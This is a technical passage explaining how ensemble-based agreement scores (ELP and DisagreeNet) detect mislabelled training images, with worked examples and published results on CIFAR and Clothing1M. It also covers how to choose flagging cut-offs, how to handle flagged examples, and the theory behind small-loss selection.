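Suppose four networks train for 100 epochs, numbered 0 to 99. All four learn example A at epoch 50. They learn example B at epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80, respectively. No network forgets a label once it has learned it.

| Epochs | Agreement on A | Agreement on B |
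|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–39 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40–49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50–59 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 60–79 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80–99 | 1 | 1 |

Each network predicts A's label in 50 epochs, which makes 200 matches out of a possible 400. The networks predict B's label in 80, 60, 40 and 20 epochs, which also makes 200 matches. Both examples therefore have an ELP of 0.5, although the networks learned A together, like a clean example, and B at scattered times, like a mislabelled one.

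In general, if the networks do not forget, ELP depends only on the average learning time:

ELP = 1 − (average learning time) / E

ELP depends only on the average time at which the networks learn an example, so it doesn't separately measure how consistent they are. The thesis describes it as capturing both when a single network learns an example and the consistency between networks, and Shwartz reasons that the score falls if some networks learn the example later than others. But the score would fall by the same amount if all the networks learned the example slightly later together, raising the average learning time equally.

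The average of TPA × (1 − TPA) over the epochs does measure spread. The product is 0 when all the networks match the given label or none do, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. For A, the average is 0. For B, the product is 0.1875 for 20 epochs, 0.25 for 20 and 0.1875 for 20 more, so the average over all 100 epochs is 0.125. If no network forgets the example after learning it, this score equals the sum of the gaps between the learning times of every pair of networks, divided by N² × E. B's six gaps are 20, 20, 20, 40, 40 and 60 epochs, so the score is 200 / (16 × 100) = 0.125.

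Spread could not replace ELP, however. A mislabelled example whose label the networks never memorise has a spread of 0, the same as a clean example that all of them learn at once. ELP separates the two, with a score near 0 for the mislabelled example and near 1 for the clean one. Spread might be useful as a second score for examples with middling ELP, such as A and B. The thesis tests two alternatives to ELP, based on the loss and on the margin, but both are averages over networks and epochs, so they do not measure spread either.

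### Why several networks still help

Training several networks is useful even though ELP ignores the differences between them, because those differences are noise in each network's score, and averaging the scores reduces that noise.

The ELP of an ensemble is the average of its networks' individual scores, because the order of averaging over networks and epochs makes no difference. Each score is the sum of a typical value for the example, which depends on the data and the training settings, and a random deviation, which depends on the starting weights, the batch order and the random flips and crops. Each network draws these separately, so the deviations are independent. The standard deviation of the average of N scores is therefore that of a single score divided by √N.

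If the epoch at which a network memorises a certain wrong label has a standard deviation of 15 epochs in a run of 100, one network's score for that example has a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over ten networks reduces this to 0.15/√10, or about 0.05. The calculation follows from the definition of ELP, but the figure of 15 epochs is only an illustration.

Different networks learn the same mislabelled example at scattered times. One network may happen to memorise the wrong label early and give the example a high score, but others will probably memorise it later and lower the average. The scores of clean examples vary much less from one run to the next because networks learn them at nearly the same time.

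To see the size of the effect, we can assume that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 and that the method flags every example scoring below 0.7.

| Typical score of the example | Flagged with one network | Flagged with ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 91% | almost 100% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 15% |

If the example with a typical score of 0.5 is mislabelled, ten networks almost always find it, while a single network misses it about once in eleven attempts. If the example with a typical score of 0.75 is clean but difficult, ten networks wrongly flag it less often than one does, but if it is mislabelled, they are more likely to miss it. Averaging brings each score closer to its typical value, which helps only if that value is on the correct side of the cut-off. Wrong labels that networks tend to learn early keep a high score however many networks one trains.

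Shwartz explains the benefit of agreement differently in the thesis. Shwartz proposes that the "slope" of agreement, meaning how quickly it rises from 0 to 1, carries extra information because agreement should rise more slowly on mislabelled examples. To test this, Shwartz chose clean and mislabelled examples that one of the networks had learned at roughly the same time, then compared the ensemble's results on them. With asymmetric noise, the two groups differed more in agreement than in the average probability of the given label for most of the training. This advantage was much less pronounced with symmetric noise.

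A and B show that ELP can't be using the slope directly. Agreement separates clean from mislabelled examples because it averages over networks. Suppose one network learns both a clean and a mislabelled example at epoch 30. The other nine networks also learn the clean one at about epoch 30. For the mislabelled one, epoch 30 was probably unusually early, and the other networks may learn it around epoch 60. The clean example then has an ELP of 0.70 and the mislabelled one has 0.43, although the first network learned both at the same epoch.

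More networks also make ties rarer. One network trained for 100 epochs can give only 101 different scores, so the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs average about 500 per possible score. Ten networks can give 1,001 different scores. Pickler and colleagues include the one-network version of ELP, in reversed form, in their benchmark. They break ties arbitrarily and point out that the choice among tied examples is then no better than random.

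### How many networks to train

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how much such scores change between runs. They trained 40 copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and scored every training image in several ways. One score was the share of training during which a network classified the image correctly, which is ELP with one network. Scores varied considerably between runs, and for most measures they varied more for harder images.

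Averaging almost always made the scores more consistent, but five runs were still not enough for a stable ranking. Between averages from two separate sets of five runs, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%), depending on the score, and 5% to 20% of the images switched between the easier and harder halves of the ranking.

This test is stricter than finding wrong labels requires. The team used the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, and many images in the middle of the ranking have almost the same score, so a small change in score moves them many places. A cut-off between clean and mislabelled examples should lie where there are fewer images, so fewer should cross it. The result is still a good reason not to trust the exact order of examples near the cut-off.

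Shwartz and colleagues ran DisagreeNet with one to ten networks to see how the number affects its flagging of mislabelled examples. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for some of their settings and, for comparison, for flagging every example.

| Dataset and noise | Flag everything | 1 network | 2 networks | 4 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% symmetric | 0.18 | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.906 | 0.936 |
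| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 0.57 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% symmetric | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% asymmetric | 0.18 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 0.57 | 0.739 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% asymmetric | 0.18 | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 0.57 | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.620 |

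Extra networks help most when there are few wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 10% asymmetric noise, the F1 more than doubles between one network and ten, and it is still rising quickly at ten (from 0.748 with seven). With 40% symmetric noise, one network is enough. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, the number of networks hardly matters. At 40% noise, even ten networks do little better than flagging every example, probably because the typical scores of clean and mislabelled examples overlap too much for averaging to help.

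These figures can't show whether extra networks improve the ranking of the examples, because F1 also depends on where the method puts its cut-off. The jump on CIFAR-100 with 10% symmetric noise, from 0.225 to 0.855, seems to come from the cut-off, since a second network reduces the random deviation by only 29%, which is unlikely to turn a nearly useless ranking into a good one. An F1 of 0.225 could mean that the method found all 5,000 wrong labels but flagged about 39,000 of the 50,000 images, or that it flagged only about 640 images, all correctly. In either case the ranking could be excellent. Measuring the ranking alone would require flagging the same number of examples each time.

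The same problem affects the more gradual rise on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. Averaging should improve the ranking there, but it also smooths the distribution of scores, which may make it easier to fit the two groups and place the cut-off between them.

### Architecture, augmentation and learning rate

For most of their experiments, Shwartz and colleagues used ten networks of the DenseNet design. Each started with a learning rate of 0.01, a number that sets the size of the weight updates, and a schedule lowered the rate smoothly towards zero during training. The thesis gives the F1 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise when the team changed these settings:

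| Change | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.918 |
| ResNet-34 instead of DenseNet | 0.839 | 0.887 |
| No augmentation | 0.832 | 0.887 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| Constant learning rate and no augmentation | 0.869 | 0.888 |

Shwartz describes the method as robust to these changes, and it keeps working under all of them, but the losses are not trivial. At 20% noise there are 10,000 wrong labels. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.903 means missing 970 of them and wrongly flagging 970 clean examples. Without augmentation the F1 is 0.832, and both numbers rise to 1,680. Removing augmentation lowers the F1 more than going from ten networks to one, which in the same setting reduces it only from 0.899 to 0.890.

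It is not clear why augmentation helps. It may delay memorisation, because the network has to learn the wrong label for many versions of the same picture, whereas general patterns carry over between versions. But augmentation also makes networks better classifiers, and the experiment changed both the training and the recorded predictions. The effect of augmentation also depends on the other settings. With a constant learning rate, removing augmentation slightly improved the F1.

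The thesis also reports results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but measures them by test accuracy after training on the examples that the method did not flag. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.6% with ResNet-18, 87.0% with ResNet-50 and 83.9% with DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise level, DenseNet was the most accurate. These accuracies depend on how well each design classifies images as well as on the quality of the flags, so they are weak evidence of how well each design scores examples.

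Training more networks of the same architecture gives a steadier estimate of each example's score, but doesn't remove the influence of that architecture. Kwok and colleagues found many images that were consistently harder for some architectures than for others. The scores of only eight such images were enough to tell a ResNet-20 from a VGG-16. Mixing architectures might remove this influence, but the scores would then depend on the mix.

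The settings that make the best classifier may not give the best scores. Pickler and colleagues cite earlier work in which cycling the learning rate up and down made wrong labels easier to detect, although classification accuracy could stay the same. The usual advice to tune for accuracy is a reasonable default, mainly because one can measure it without knowing which labels are wrong.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

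ELP requires N complete training runs. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and 100 epochs, one run takes about 156,000 weight updates, and ten runs take about 1.6 million. Training a classifier on the cleaned data takes one more run. With ten GPUs, the ten runs can take place in parallel and finish in the time of one, but the total computation is still ten times as high. This is practical for CIFAR-10 but much less so for a million shop photographs or a large modern network.

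The simplest way to reduce computation is to train fewer networks. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, two networks reached an F1 of 0.939, compared with 0.941 for ten. Using fewer networks is risky if the share of wrong labels may be small or the errors may be asymmetric, and one rarely knows this in advance.

Another idea is to get more information from each run by combining several scores, such as the loss, the margin and the share of correct predictions. Kwok and colleagues tried something close to this. A single underlying measure of difficulty explained about 85% of the variation between their scores, but when they used it as a score, it was about as unstable between sets of runs as the individual scores. Combining scores from the same run is therefore a poor substitute for additional runs.

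One can also treat the successive states of a single network as the ensemble. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey of detection methods, classes the area under the margin this way. That method adds up an example's margin, its raw score for the given label minus the highest score for any other label, over one training run. ELP with one network does the same with a match or mismatch in place of the margin. Such methods need only one run, but all the states share the same starting weights and training history. If the network by chance memorises a wrong label early, that affects every later state, and adding more states does not average out the effect.

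In *Forget Me Not*, Stern and colleagues compared saved states, or checkpoints, with separately trained networks. Their method, Knowledge Fusion, finds the checkpoint that corrects the most of the final network's errors on held-out images. It then combines the predictions of that checkpoint and its neighbours with those of the final network, and repeats the search until accuracy stops improving. They measured test accuracy, in percent, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

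| Dataset and noise | One network | Checkpoints of one run | Separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 78.9 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% asymmetric | 67.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 50.0 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20% symmetric | 56.3 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40% symmetric | 49.8 | 55.7 | 57.6 |

With asymmetric noise, checkpoints from one run did better than an ordinary ensemble and used a fraction of the training compute. With symmetric noise or no added noise, the ensemble did better. The experiments tested classification of new images, and the method needs held-out images to choose its checkpoints, so we can't tell from these results how well checkpoints would flag wrong labels. ELP already uses every epoch of every run, and extra networks add independent training runs, which checkpoints from one run can't provide.

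Because ELP is an average, it is easy to train networks in stages and stop when adding more makes no difference. One can train four, split them into two pairs, score the examples with each pair, and check how many of the lowest-scoring examples the pairs have in common. If the lists differ a lot, more networks are worth training, and the first four still count towards the final score.

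## Setting the cut-off and acting on the flags

ELP ranks the training examples from most to least suspicious, but it doesn't show how many to flag. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz and colleagues take the cut-off from the distribution of the scores. After calculating ELP, DisagreeNet has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture of two beta distributions to the scores, one for mislabelled and one for clean examples.
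2. Find the score at which the two fitted curves cross.
3. Flag every example that scores lower.
4. Divide the number of flags by the size of the training set to estimate the noise rate.

### Fitting the two distributions

A beta distribution describes numbers between 0 and 1. Its density at score x is

f(x) = [Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α) × Γ(β))] × x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions (for a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!), and the term in square brackets only makes the area under the curve equal 1. The mean is α / (α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α and β grow. Unlike a bell curve, a beta curve can be lopsided, which suits clean examples because their scores cluster near 1.

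The mixture adds two such curves, each multiplied by a weight, the share of examples in that group. To fit a curve to a group one must know which examples belong to it, and to know that one needs the curves. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, get round this by alternating between the two. They fitted the training loss, but the procedure is the same for ELP:

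1. Start from a rough guess, for example that all scores below 0.5 belong to the mislabelled group.
2. Calculate each example's membership probability, the chance that it belongs to the mislabelled group. With weights λ₁ (mislabelled) and λ₂ (clean), it is wᵢ = λ₁f₁(xᵢ) / [λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + λ₂f₂(xᵢ)].
3. Calculate the group's weighted mean, m = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, and weighted variance, s² = Σwᵢ(xᵢ − m)² / Σwᵢ.
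4. Turn these into the two parameters: α = m × [m(1 − m)/s² − 1] and β = α(1 − m)/m.
5. Set the group's weight to the average of the wᵢ.
6. Do steps 3 to 5 for the clean group with 1 − wᵢ in place of wᵢ, then return to step 2. Stop when the values settle. Arazo and colleagues allow at most ten rounds.

For example, suppose five scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have probabilities 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 of belonging to the low-scoring group. The group's weighted mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25)/2.5 = 0.30, and its weighted variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.02)/2.5 = 0.012. The beta parameters are then α = 0.3 × (0.21/0.012 − 1) = 4.95 and β = 11.55, and the mixture weight is 0.5. The example at 0.5 counts as half a member of each group until the next round updates its probability.

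The density can be zero or infinite at scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Arazo and colleagues move these scores to 0.0001 and 0.9999. This matters for ELP because a label that no network ever predicts scores exactly 0.

### Where the curves cross

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, of which 10,000 are mislabelled. The mislabelled examples have a mean ELP of 0.3, the clean ones have a mean of 0.8, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. The formulas in step 4 then give Beta(6, 14) with weight 0.2 and Beta(12, 3) with weight 0.8. Around the middle of the range the mixture looks like this:

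| ELP | Mislabelled curve × 0.2 | Clean curve × 0.8 | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.013 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 0.124 | 0.107 | 54% |
| 0.55 | 0.051 | 0.246 | 17% |
| 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.507 | 3% |

The weighted curves cross near 0.50, where an example is as likely to be mislabelled as clean, and the unweighted curves cross near 0.54. The instruction to cut at the intersection of the two components could mean either point, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one.

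| Cut | Wrong labels missed | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Recall | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, with weights | 291 | 284 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.54, without weights | 124 | 616 | 94.1% | 98.8% | 21.0% |

The higher cut finds 167 more wrong labels but also flags 332 more correct ones. The weighted cut makes the fewest mistakes in total, provided the fitted curves are right. The two cuts differ most when mislabelled examples are rare, and are the same when half the labels are wrong.

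The beta curves for the clean and mislabelled groups can cross twice. If the mislabelled group is very spread out, say Beta(2, 2) with weight 0.2, its curve lies above the clean one again for scores over about 0.9986. Flagging every example with a probability above one half of belonging to the mislabelled group would then flag the easiest examples in the dataset, so it is safer to flag only examples that score below the lower crossing.

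### How good the noise estimates are

Shwartz and colleagues report good estimates on artificial noise, especially symmetric noise. On two real datasets, the results were very different:

| Dataset | Presumed noise rate | DisagreeNet's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N | 8% | 7.8% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 17% |

The Animal-10N figure is close, but a close count doesn't mean that DisagreeNet flagged the right examples. The Clothing1M figure is too low. The presumed rate there is reliable, since Pickler and colleagues found 38.26% wrong labels among the training examples that have both a shop label and a checked one. Even if all of DisagreeNet's flags were right, they would cover only 17/38, or 45%, of the wrong labels. Removing the flagged examples would leave a quarter of the remaining labels wrong.

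One cause of low estimates is overlap between the groups' scores. If the 10,000 mislabelled and 40,000 clean examples had mean scores of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.8, with distributions Beta(12, 12) and Beta(14, 6), the weighted curves would cross near 0.53. A cut there would flag 6,044 mislabelled and 2,113 clean examples, giving an estimate of 16.3% when the true rate is 20%. The estimate is low because the cut misses 3,956 mislabelled examples, more than the number of clean ones it wrongly flags.

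Averaging the membership probabilities over all examples avoids this bias, because an example with a 30% chance of being mislabelled then counts as 0.3 of a wrong label instead of none. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this way of estimating the noise rate for mixtures fitted to the loss. In the overlapping example, it gives 20%. The average needs no extra computation because it equals the fitted weight of the mislabelled group. A large gap between this weight and the count suggests that the groups overlap.

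Averaging can't help when networks learn the wrong labels as readily as the right ones. In one Clothing1M class, Pickler and colleagues found 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the detection methods they tried did no better there than random flagging. Mislabelled examples like these probably get high scores and end up in the clean group.

The ranking may still be useful despite the low estimate on Clothing1M. Pickler and colleagues flagged 38% of the checked examples using the one-network version of ELP and found about 70% of the wrong labels. Their networks and training data differed from those of Shwartz and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the cut-off.

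### When the scores form one peak

Fitting two curves to the scores produces two curves even if there is only one group. If every label were right and all scores followed Beta(12, 3), two identical copies of that curve would fit perfectly with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, or any other pair that sums to 1, so the fitted noise rate would be meaningless. Real scores never follow a beta curve exactly, so in practice the second curve tends to fit the long lower tail, where the difficult clean examples are.

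A cut-off based on the loss can flag far too many examples. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the beta mixture of Arazo and colleagues to datasets with no added noise. It flagged 15.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 10.7% of ImageNet. Both datasets contain some errors, but CIFAR-10 surely doesn't contain that many.

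Two real groups can also produce a single peak. In the overlapping example, the combined curve rises steadily to one peak a little above 0.7, and the 10,000 mislabelled examples only thicken its left side. The fit can still separate the groups if both follow beta curves, but the data don't confirm that they do.

ELP is more likely to show two peaks than some other scores. With 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, Shwartz and colleagues found two peaks in ELP but only one each in the average loss and average margin. Real errors are harder to separate this way. Pleiss and colleagues plotted their margin score for several real datasets, including web photographs and Clothing1M, and found no second peak in any of them. ELP may do better on the same data, but one shouldn't assume it.

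Before trusting the cut, it is worth drawing a histogram with the two weighted curves and their sum on top. Bins 0.02 wide are narrow enough. In the well-separated example, the histogram has a small peak near 0.28, a tall one near 0.85 and a clear valley near 0.50, where the cut falls. The cut is suspect if it falls on the slope of the only peak, if it moves a lot when the fit starts from a different guess, or if a fitted curve stretches across the whole range. When few labels are wrong, the peak at the low end may be too small to see unless the vertical axis is logarithmic.

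### Other ways to choose the cut-off

If the noise rate is known, one can skip the mixture and flag that share of the examples, starting from the lowest score. The number of flags then equals the number of wrong labels, so precision and recall are equal. In the overlapping example, recall rises from 60% to 69% and precision falls from 74% to 69%. Shwartz and colleagues used this method when they compared DisagreeNet with methods that require the noise rate as an input.

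The rate is rarely known in advance, but it can be estimated by checking a small random sample of labels. If 80 of 400 are wrong, the rate is about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. Estimating the rate this way is probably the best choice for a dataset like Clothing1M, where the mixture's estimate is far off and a sample of a few hundred would have revealed it. However, an error in the rate changes how many examples are flagged. If 30% of a dataset with 20% noise is flagged, precision can't exceed 67%, even if the ranking is perfect.

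#### A budget for human review

If people will check the flagged examples, the number they can check may determine the cut-off. They start with the lowest-scoring examples and work up until the budget runs out. Pickler and colleagues calculate that if the budget covers a share b of the dataset and a larger share η is mislabelled, even a perfect ranking misses 1 − b/η of the wrong labels. Random checking misses 1 − b. With 20% noise and a budget of 5%, a perfect ranking misses 75% of the wrong labels and random checking misses 95%.

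Setting the cut-off by review budget requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Reviewers can also report how many errors they find in each batch of, say, 200, and stop early if they find too few to justify the work.

#### Deliberately mislabelled probes

Pleiss and colleagues plant examples they know to be mislabelled, called threshold samples, and check their scores. The score is the area under the margin, calculated as the average margin over the epochs.

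1. From N training examples in c classes, pick N/(c + 1) at random. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 4,091.
2. Label all of them as an additional class that doesn't exist, and add an output for it to the network.
3. Train until the first drop in the learning rate, about halfway through a normal run, and calculate every example's score.
4. Take the 99th percentile of the probes' scores as the cut-off.
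5. Flag every ordinary example that scores at or below it.
6. Repeat with different probes, so that the examples used as probes in the earlier run also get a verdict.

The invented class ensures that every probe is mislabelled. With a random label from the existing classes, a probe that already had a wrong label might receive the right one. The two half-length runs take about as much computation as one ordinary run.

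If real mislabelled examples behave like the probes, about 99% of them fall below the cut-off. This figure describes only recall, since difficult clean examples may score as low as the probes do. On the ordinary datasets that the beta mixture over-flagged, the probe cut-off flagged far fewer examples, 3.0% of CIFAR-10 and 2.7% of ImageNet. Probes are therefore a good choice when errors may be rare and the scores may have no second peak.

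Probes work badly when labelling errors are consistent. Suppose 40% of birds carry the label "dog". The network learns to give a bird roughly 60% "bird" and 40% "dog", so on a mislabelled bird the probability of "dog" is not far below that of "bird". A probe's picture has no features associated with the invented class, so with c real classes the invented one gets only about 1/(c + 1) of the probability, or 9% when c is ten. The probes therefore score lower than the real errors, and the cut-off is too low. Precision and recall were both high at 20% asymmetric noise, but recall fell sharply at 30% and 40%. On Clothing1M, probes flagged 10.7% of the examples, fewer than DisagreeNet. On a subset of 100,000 photographs, they flagged 16.7%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that errors may be harder to find in larger datasets, because networks need more training to memorise them.

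One could set the cut-off for ELP in the same way, by including probes in the training data of all ten networks. This would require a second set of ten networks, because every example needs a score from a run in which it was not a probe.

#### A small checked sample

With a few hundred to a few thousand checked labels, one can calculate precision and recall at any cut-off and pick the best one. This works even if the scores have one peak or the errors are consistent. A random 1% of 50,000 examples contains about 100 wrong labels at 20% noise but only 10 at 2%, which is too few to set a cut-off. Checking, say, 50 examples from each band of scores and weighting the results by the size of the band is more efficient.

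Pickler and colleagues used checked samples to choose which epochs to average over, not to set the cut-off. The gains were mostly marginal, and checking more than 10% of the data helped little more. They argue that the effort is often better spent on correcting flagged examples. That argument is weaker for setting the cut-off, because the Clothing1M estimate shows there is much to gain there.

### What to do with flagged examples

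The overlapping example, with 6,044 correct flags, 2,113 false ones and 3,956 missed errors, shows how the possible actions differ.

| Action | Labelled examples left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20.0% | None |
| Remove | 41,843 | 3,956 | 9.5% | A useful example |
| Keep the image without its label | 41,843 | 3,956 | 9.5% | The label, but not the image |
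| Relabel with the networks' prediction | 50,000 | 6,673 | 13.3% | Usually a new wrong label |
| Ask a person who is always right | 50,000 | 3,956 | 7.9% | One unnecessary check |
| Ask a person who is wrong 18% of the time | 50,000 | 5,424 | 10.8% | A check, and sometimes a new wrong label |

The row for automatic relabelling is based on the assumptions that the networks' prediction corrects 90% of the mislabelled examples and that every false flag gets a wrong label. The second assumption is pessimistic but plausible. A clean example has a low ELP because the networks mostly predicted some other class, so replacing its label with their most common prediction usually makes a correct label wrong. Automatic relabelling therefore needs a strict cut-off with high precision.

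Removal is the simplest option, but it does more harm than the number of false flags suggests. The wrongly flagged examples are the clean ones that are hardest for networks to learn, such as dogs of an uncommon breed, and removing them may leave a rare type with hardly any examples. Pleiss and colleagues tested INCV, a method that filters examples by repeated cross-validation, on ordinary CIFAR-100. It flagged 27% of the images, and test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%, which they attributed to discarding too much data. Removing 13% with their own method lowered the error to 31.8%, so moderate removal can help even on a fairly clean dataset.

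Semi-supervised learning can use a flagged image without its label. It trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, typically by having the network guess the missing labels and learn from its more confident guesses. A false flag then does less harm than removing the image would, since the image still contributes to training. But the network may guess wrong on a difficult image, and Shwartz and colleagues left these methods out of their tests because they require extra assumptions and heavy computation.

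False flags do the least harm when people review the flagged pictures, and the 2,113 unnecessary checks are cheap at crowd-work prices. The reviewers' accuracy matters more. The 18% in the table is the error rate of a single worker on CIFAR-10N, and flagged pictures are likely to be harder than average, so it would be sensible to have several workers or an expert check each one.

Training can also use the probability that an example is mislabelled directly, without a cut-off. Arazo and colleagues use it to weight a blend of the given label and the network's own prediction. If an example has a 17% chance of being mislabelled, its given label gets 83% of the weight. Wrongly suspecting a correct label therefore reduces its influence instead of removing it.

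The harms in the table can also guide the cut-off. If a missed error does M units of harm and a false flag does F, it is better to flag an example when its chance of being mislabelled exceeds F/(F + M). When M and F are equal, this threshold is one half, which is the weighted crossing. In the well-separated example, the unweighted crossing at 0.54 corresponds to a 20% chance of being mislabelled, so it would be the right cut-off if a missed error did four times as much harm as a false flag.

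For human review the rule is slightly different, because every flag requires a check, including the correct ones. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing an extra check, every example with more than a 5% chance of being mislabelled is worth checking, which moves the cut-off from 0.50 to about 0.59. This takes about 1,270 more checks and finds about 250 more wrong labels, leaving roughly 40 of the original 10,000 undetected.

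## How loss-based and small-loss selection work

ELP depends only on whether a network predicts an example's given label. Most earlier methods use the training loss instead, which also depends on how much probability the network puts on that label. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled and usually trains only on those. It relies on networks fitting most clean labels before most wrong ones, which leaves a period when the wrong labels still have a large loss.

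### When a small loss marks a correct label

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out conditions under which the ranking by loss is correct. They assume that each picture has one true class and that the chance of each wrong label depends only on that class. Let T(dog, cat) be the share of dogs whose given label is "cat", and T(cat, cat) the share of cats with the right label. The argument has four steps:

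1. Imagine a network that reaches the lowest possible average loss on an unlimited supply of noisy data, so that it can't memorise individual examples. Its probabilities then equal the label frequencies. On any picture of a cat, it gives "cat" the probability T(cat, cat) and "dog" the probability T(cat, dog).
2. A cat labelled "cat" therefore has a loss of −ln T(cat, cat), and a dog labelled "cat" has a loss of −ln T(dog, cat).
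3. The correctly labelled cat has the smaller loss if T(cat, cat) is larger than T(dog, cat), which means that cats keep their label more often than dogs receive it.
4. A real network only approximates the ideal one. If none of its probabilities is off by more than ε, the order still holds as long as ε is less than half the gap between T(cat, cat) and T(dog, cat).

The formulas give these values for ten classes:

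| Noise | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label | Largest safe error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 0.22 | 3.81 | 0.39 |
| 40% symmetric | 0.51 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| 20% pairflip | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| 45% pairflip | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

An error of five percentage points in the network's probabilities can reverse the order of clean and mislabelled examples under 45% pairflip noise, whereas it takes an error of 28 points under 40% symmetric noise.

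The theory does not cover a network that has memorised its training set, because such a network puts nearly all its probability on each example's given label. It also does not cover instance-dependent noise. If 60% of people would call a certain dark photograph of a truck an automobile, even the ideal network gives "automobile" more probability than "truck", so the wrong label has a smaller loss than the right one.

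Step 3 compares examples with the same given label. The comparison can fail across labels. Suppose 70% of cats have wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile". A correctly labelled cat has a loss of 1.20, while a truck labelled "automobile" has a loss of only 0.92. Gui and colleagues therefore average each example's loss over the epochs and select the examples with the smallest averages separately within each given label. If a fraction η of the examples with a given label are mislabelled, they suggest keeping a fraction equal to the larger of 1 − 1.2η and 0.8(1 − η). At 20% noise this is 76%, slightly less than the 80% that are correctly labelled.

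The same theory supports comparing the network's prediction with the given label. In the example, the ideal network predicts "cat" for the cat and "truck" for the truck, so this comparison judges both labels correctly without splitting the data by label. Gui and colleagues prove that the ideal network always predicts the true class if examples of each class get the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. This is a reason to use scores such as ELP, but a real network's errors can flip a prediction too. With 45% pairflip noise, an error of five points is again enough to do so.

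### The three choices behind a score

Pickler and colleagues describe most detection methods by three choices:

1. **Whether the network trained on the example it scores.** If it did, the score is in-sample. If it didn't, the score is out-of-sample.
2. **What the method measures at each epoch.** This can be the loss, the margin, or whether the predicted class differs from the given label, which they call class prediction disagreement (CPD).
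3. **How the method combines the epochs.** It can use only the last one, average the measurements, or average the network's probabilities first and measure once at the end.

Out-of-sample scoring prevents a network from memorising the labels it is used to check. One splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part held out, then scores every example with the network that was not trained on it. The best-known method of this kind is confident learning. For each class, it calculates the average probability that the networks give that class on examples labelled with it. It flags an example as possibly mislabelled if the example's probability for a class other than its given label exceeds that class's average. However, each network learns from less data, and holding examples out does not help against errors that follow a pattern, because the network learns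 the pattern from the other examples.

DisagreeNet is in-sample, since every network trains on the whole set. Averaging the CPD over the epochs gives the one-network version of ELP in reverse:

Mean-CPD = (1/E) × Σₑ 1[fₑ(x) ≠ y] = 1 − ELP

Here fₑ(x) is the class the network predicts at epoch e. An example that matches in 70 of 100 epochs has an ELP of 0.70 and a Mean-CPD of 0.30. The two scores rank the examples in exactly opposite order, with the same ties.

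Two other methods are nearly the same as one-network ELP. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts the mismatches, calls the count the "wrong event", and fits two beta distributions to it, as DisagreeNet does to ELP. It fits each class separately, because a network mispredicts hard classes more often even when their labels are right. DisagreeNet's single fit for the whole dataset ignores these differences between classes, which the ideal network above would not have. Late Stopping scores an example by the first epoch at which the network predicts its given label. If the network never forgets a label it has learned, this ranks examples exactly as ELP does.

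### Selecting by the latest loss

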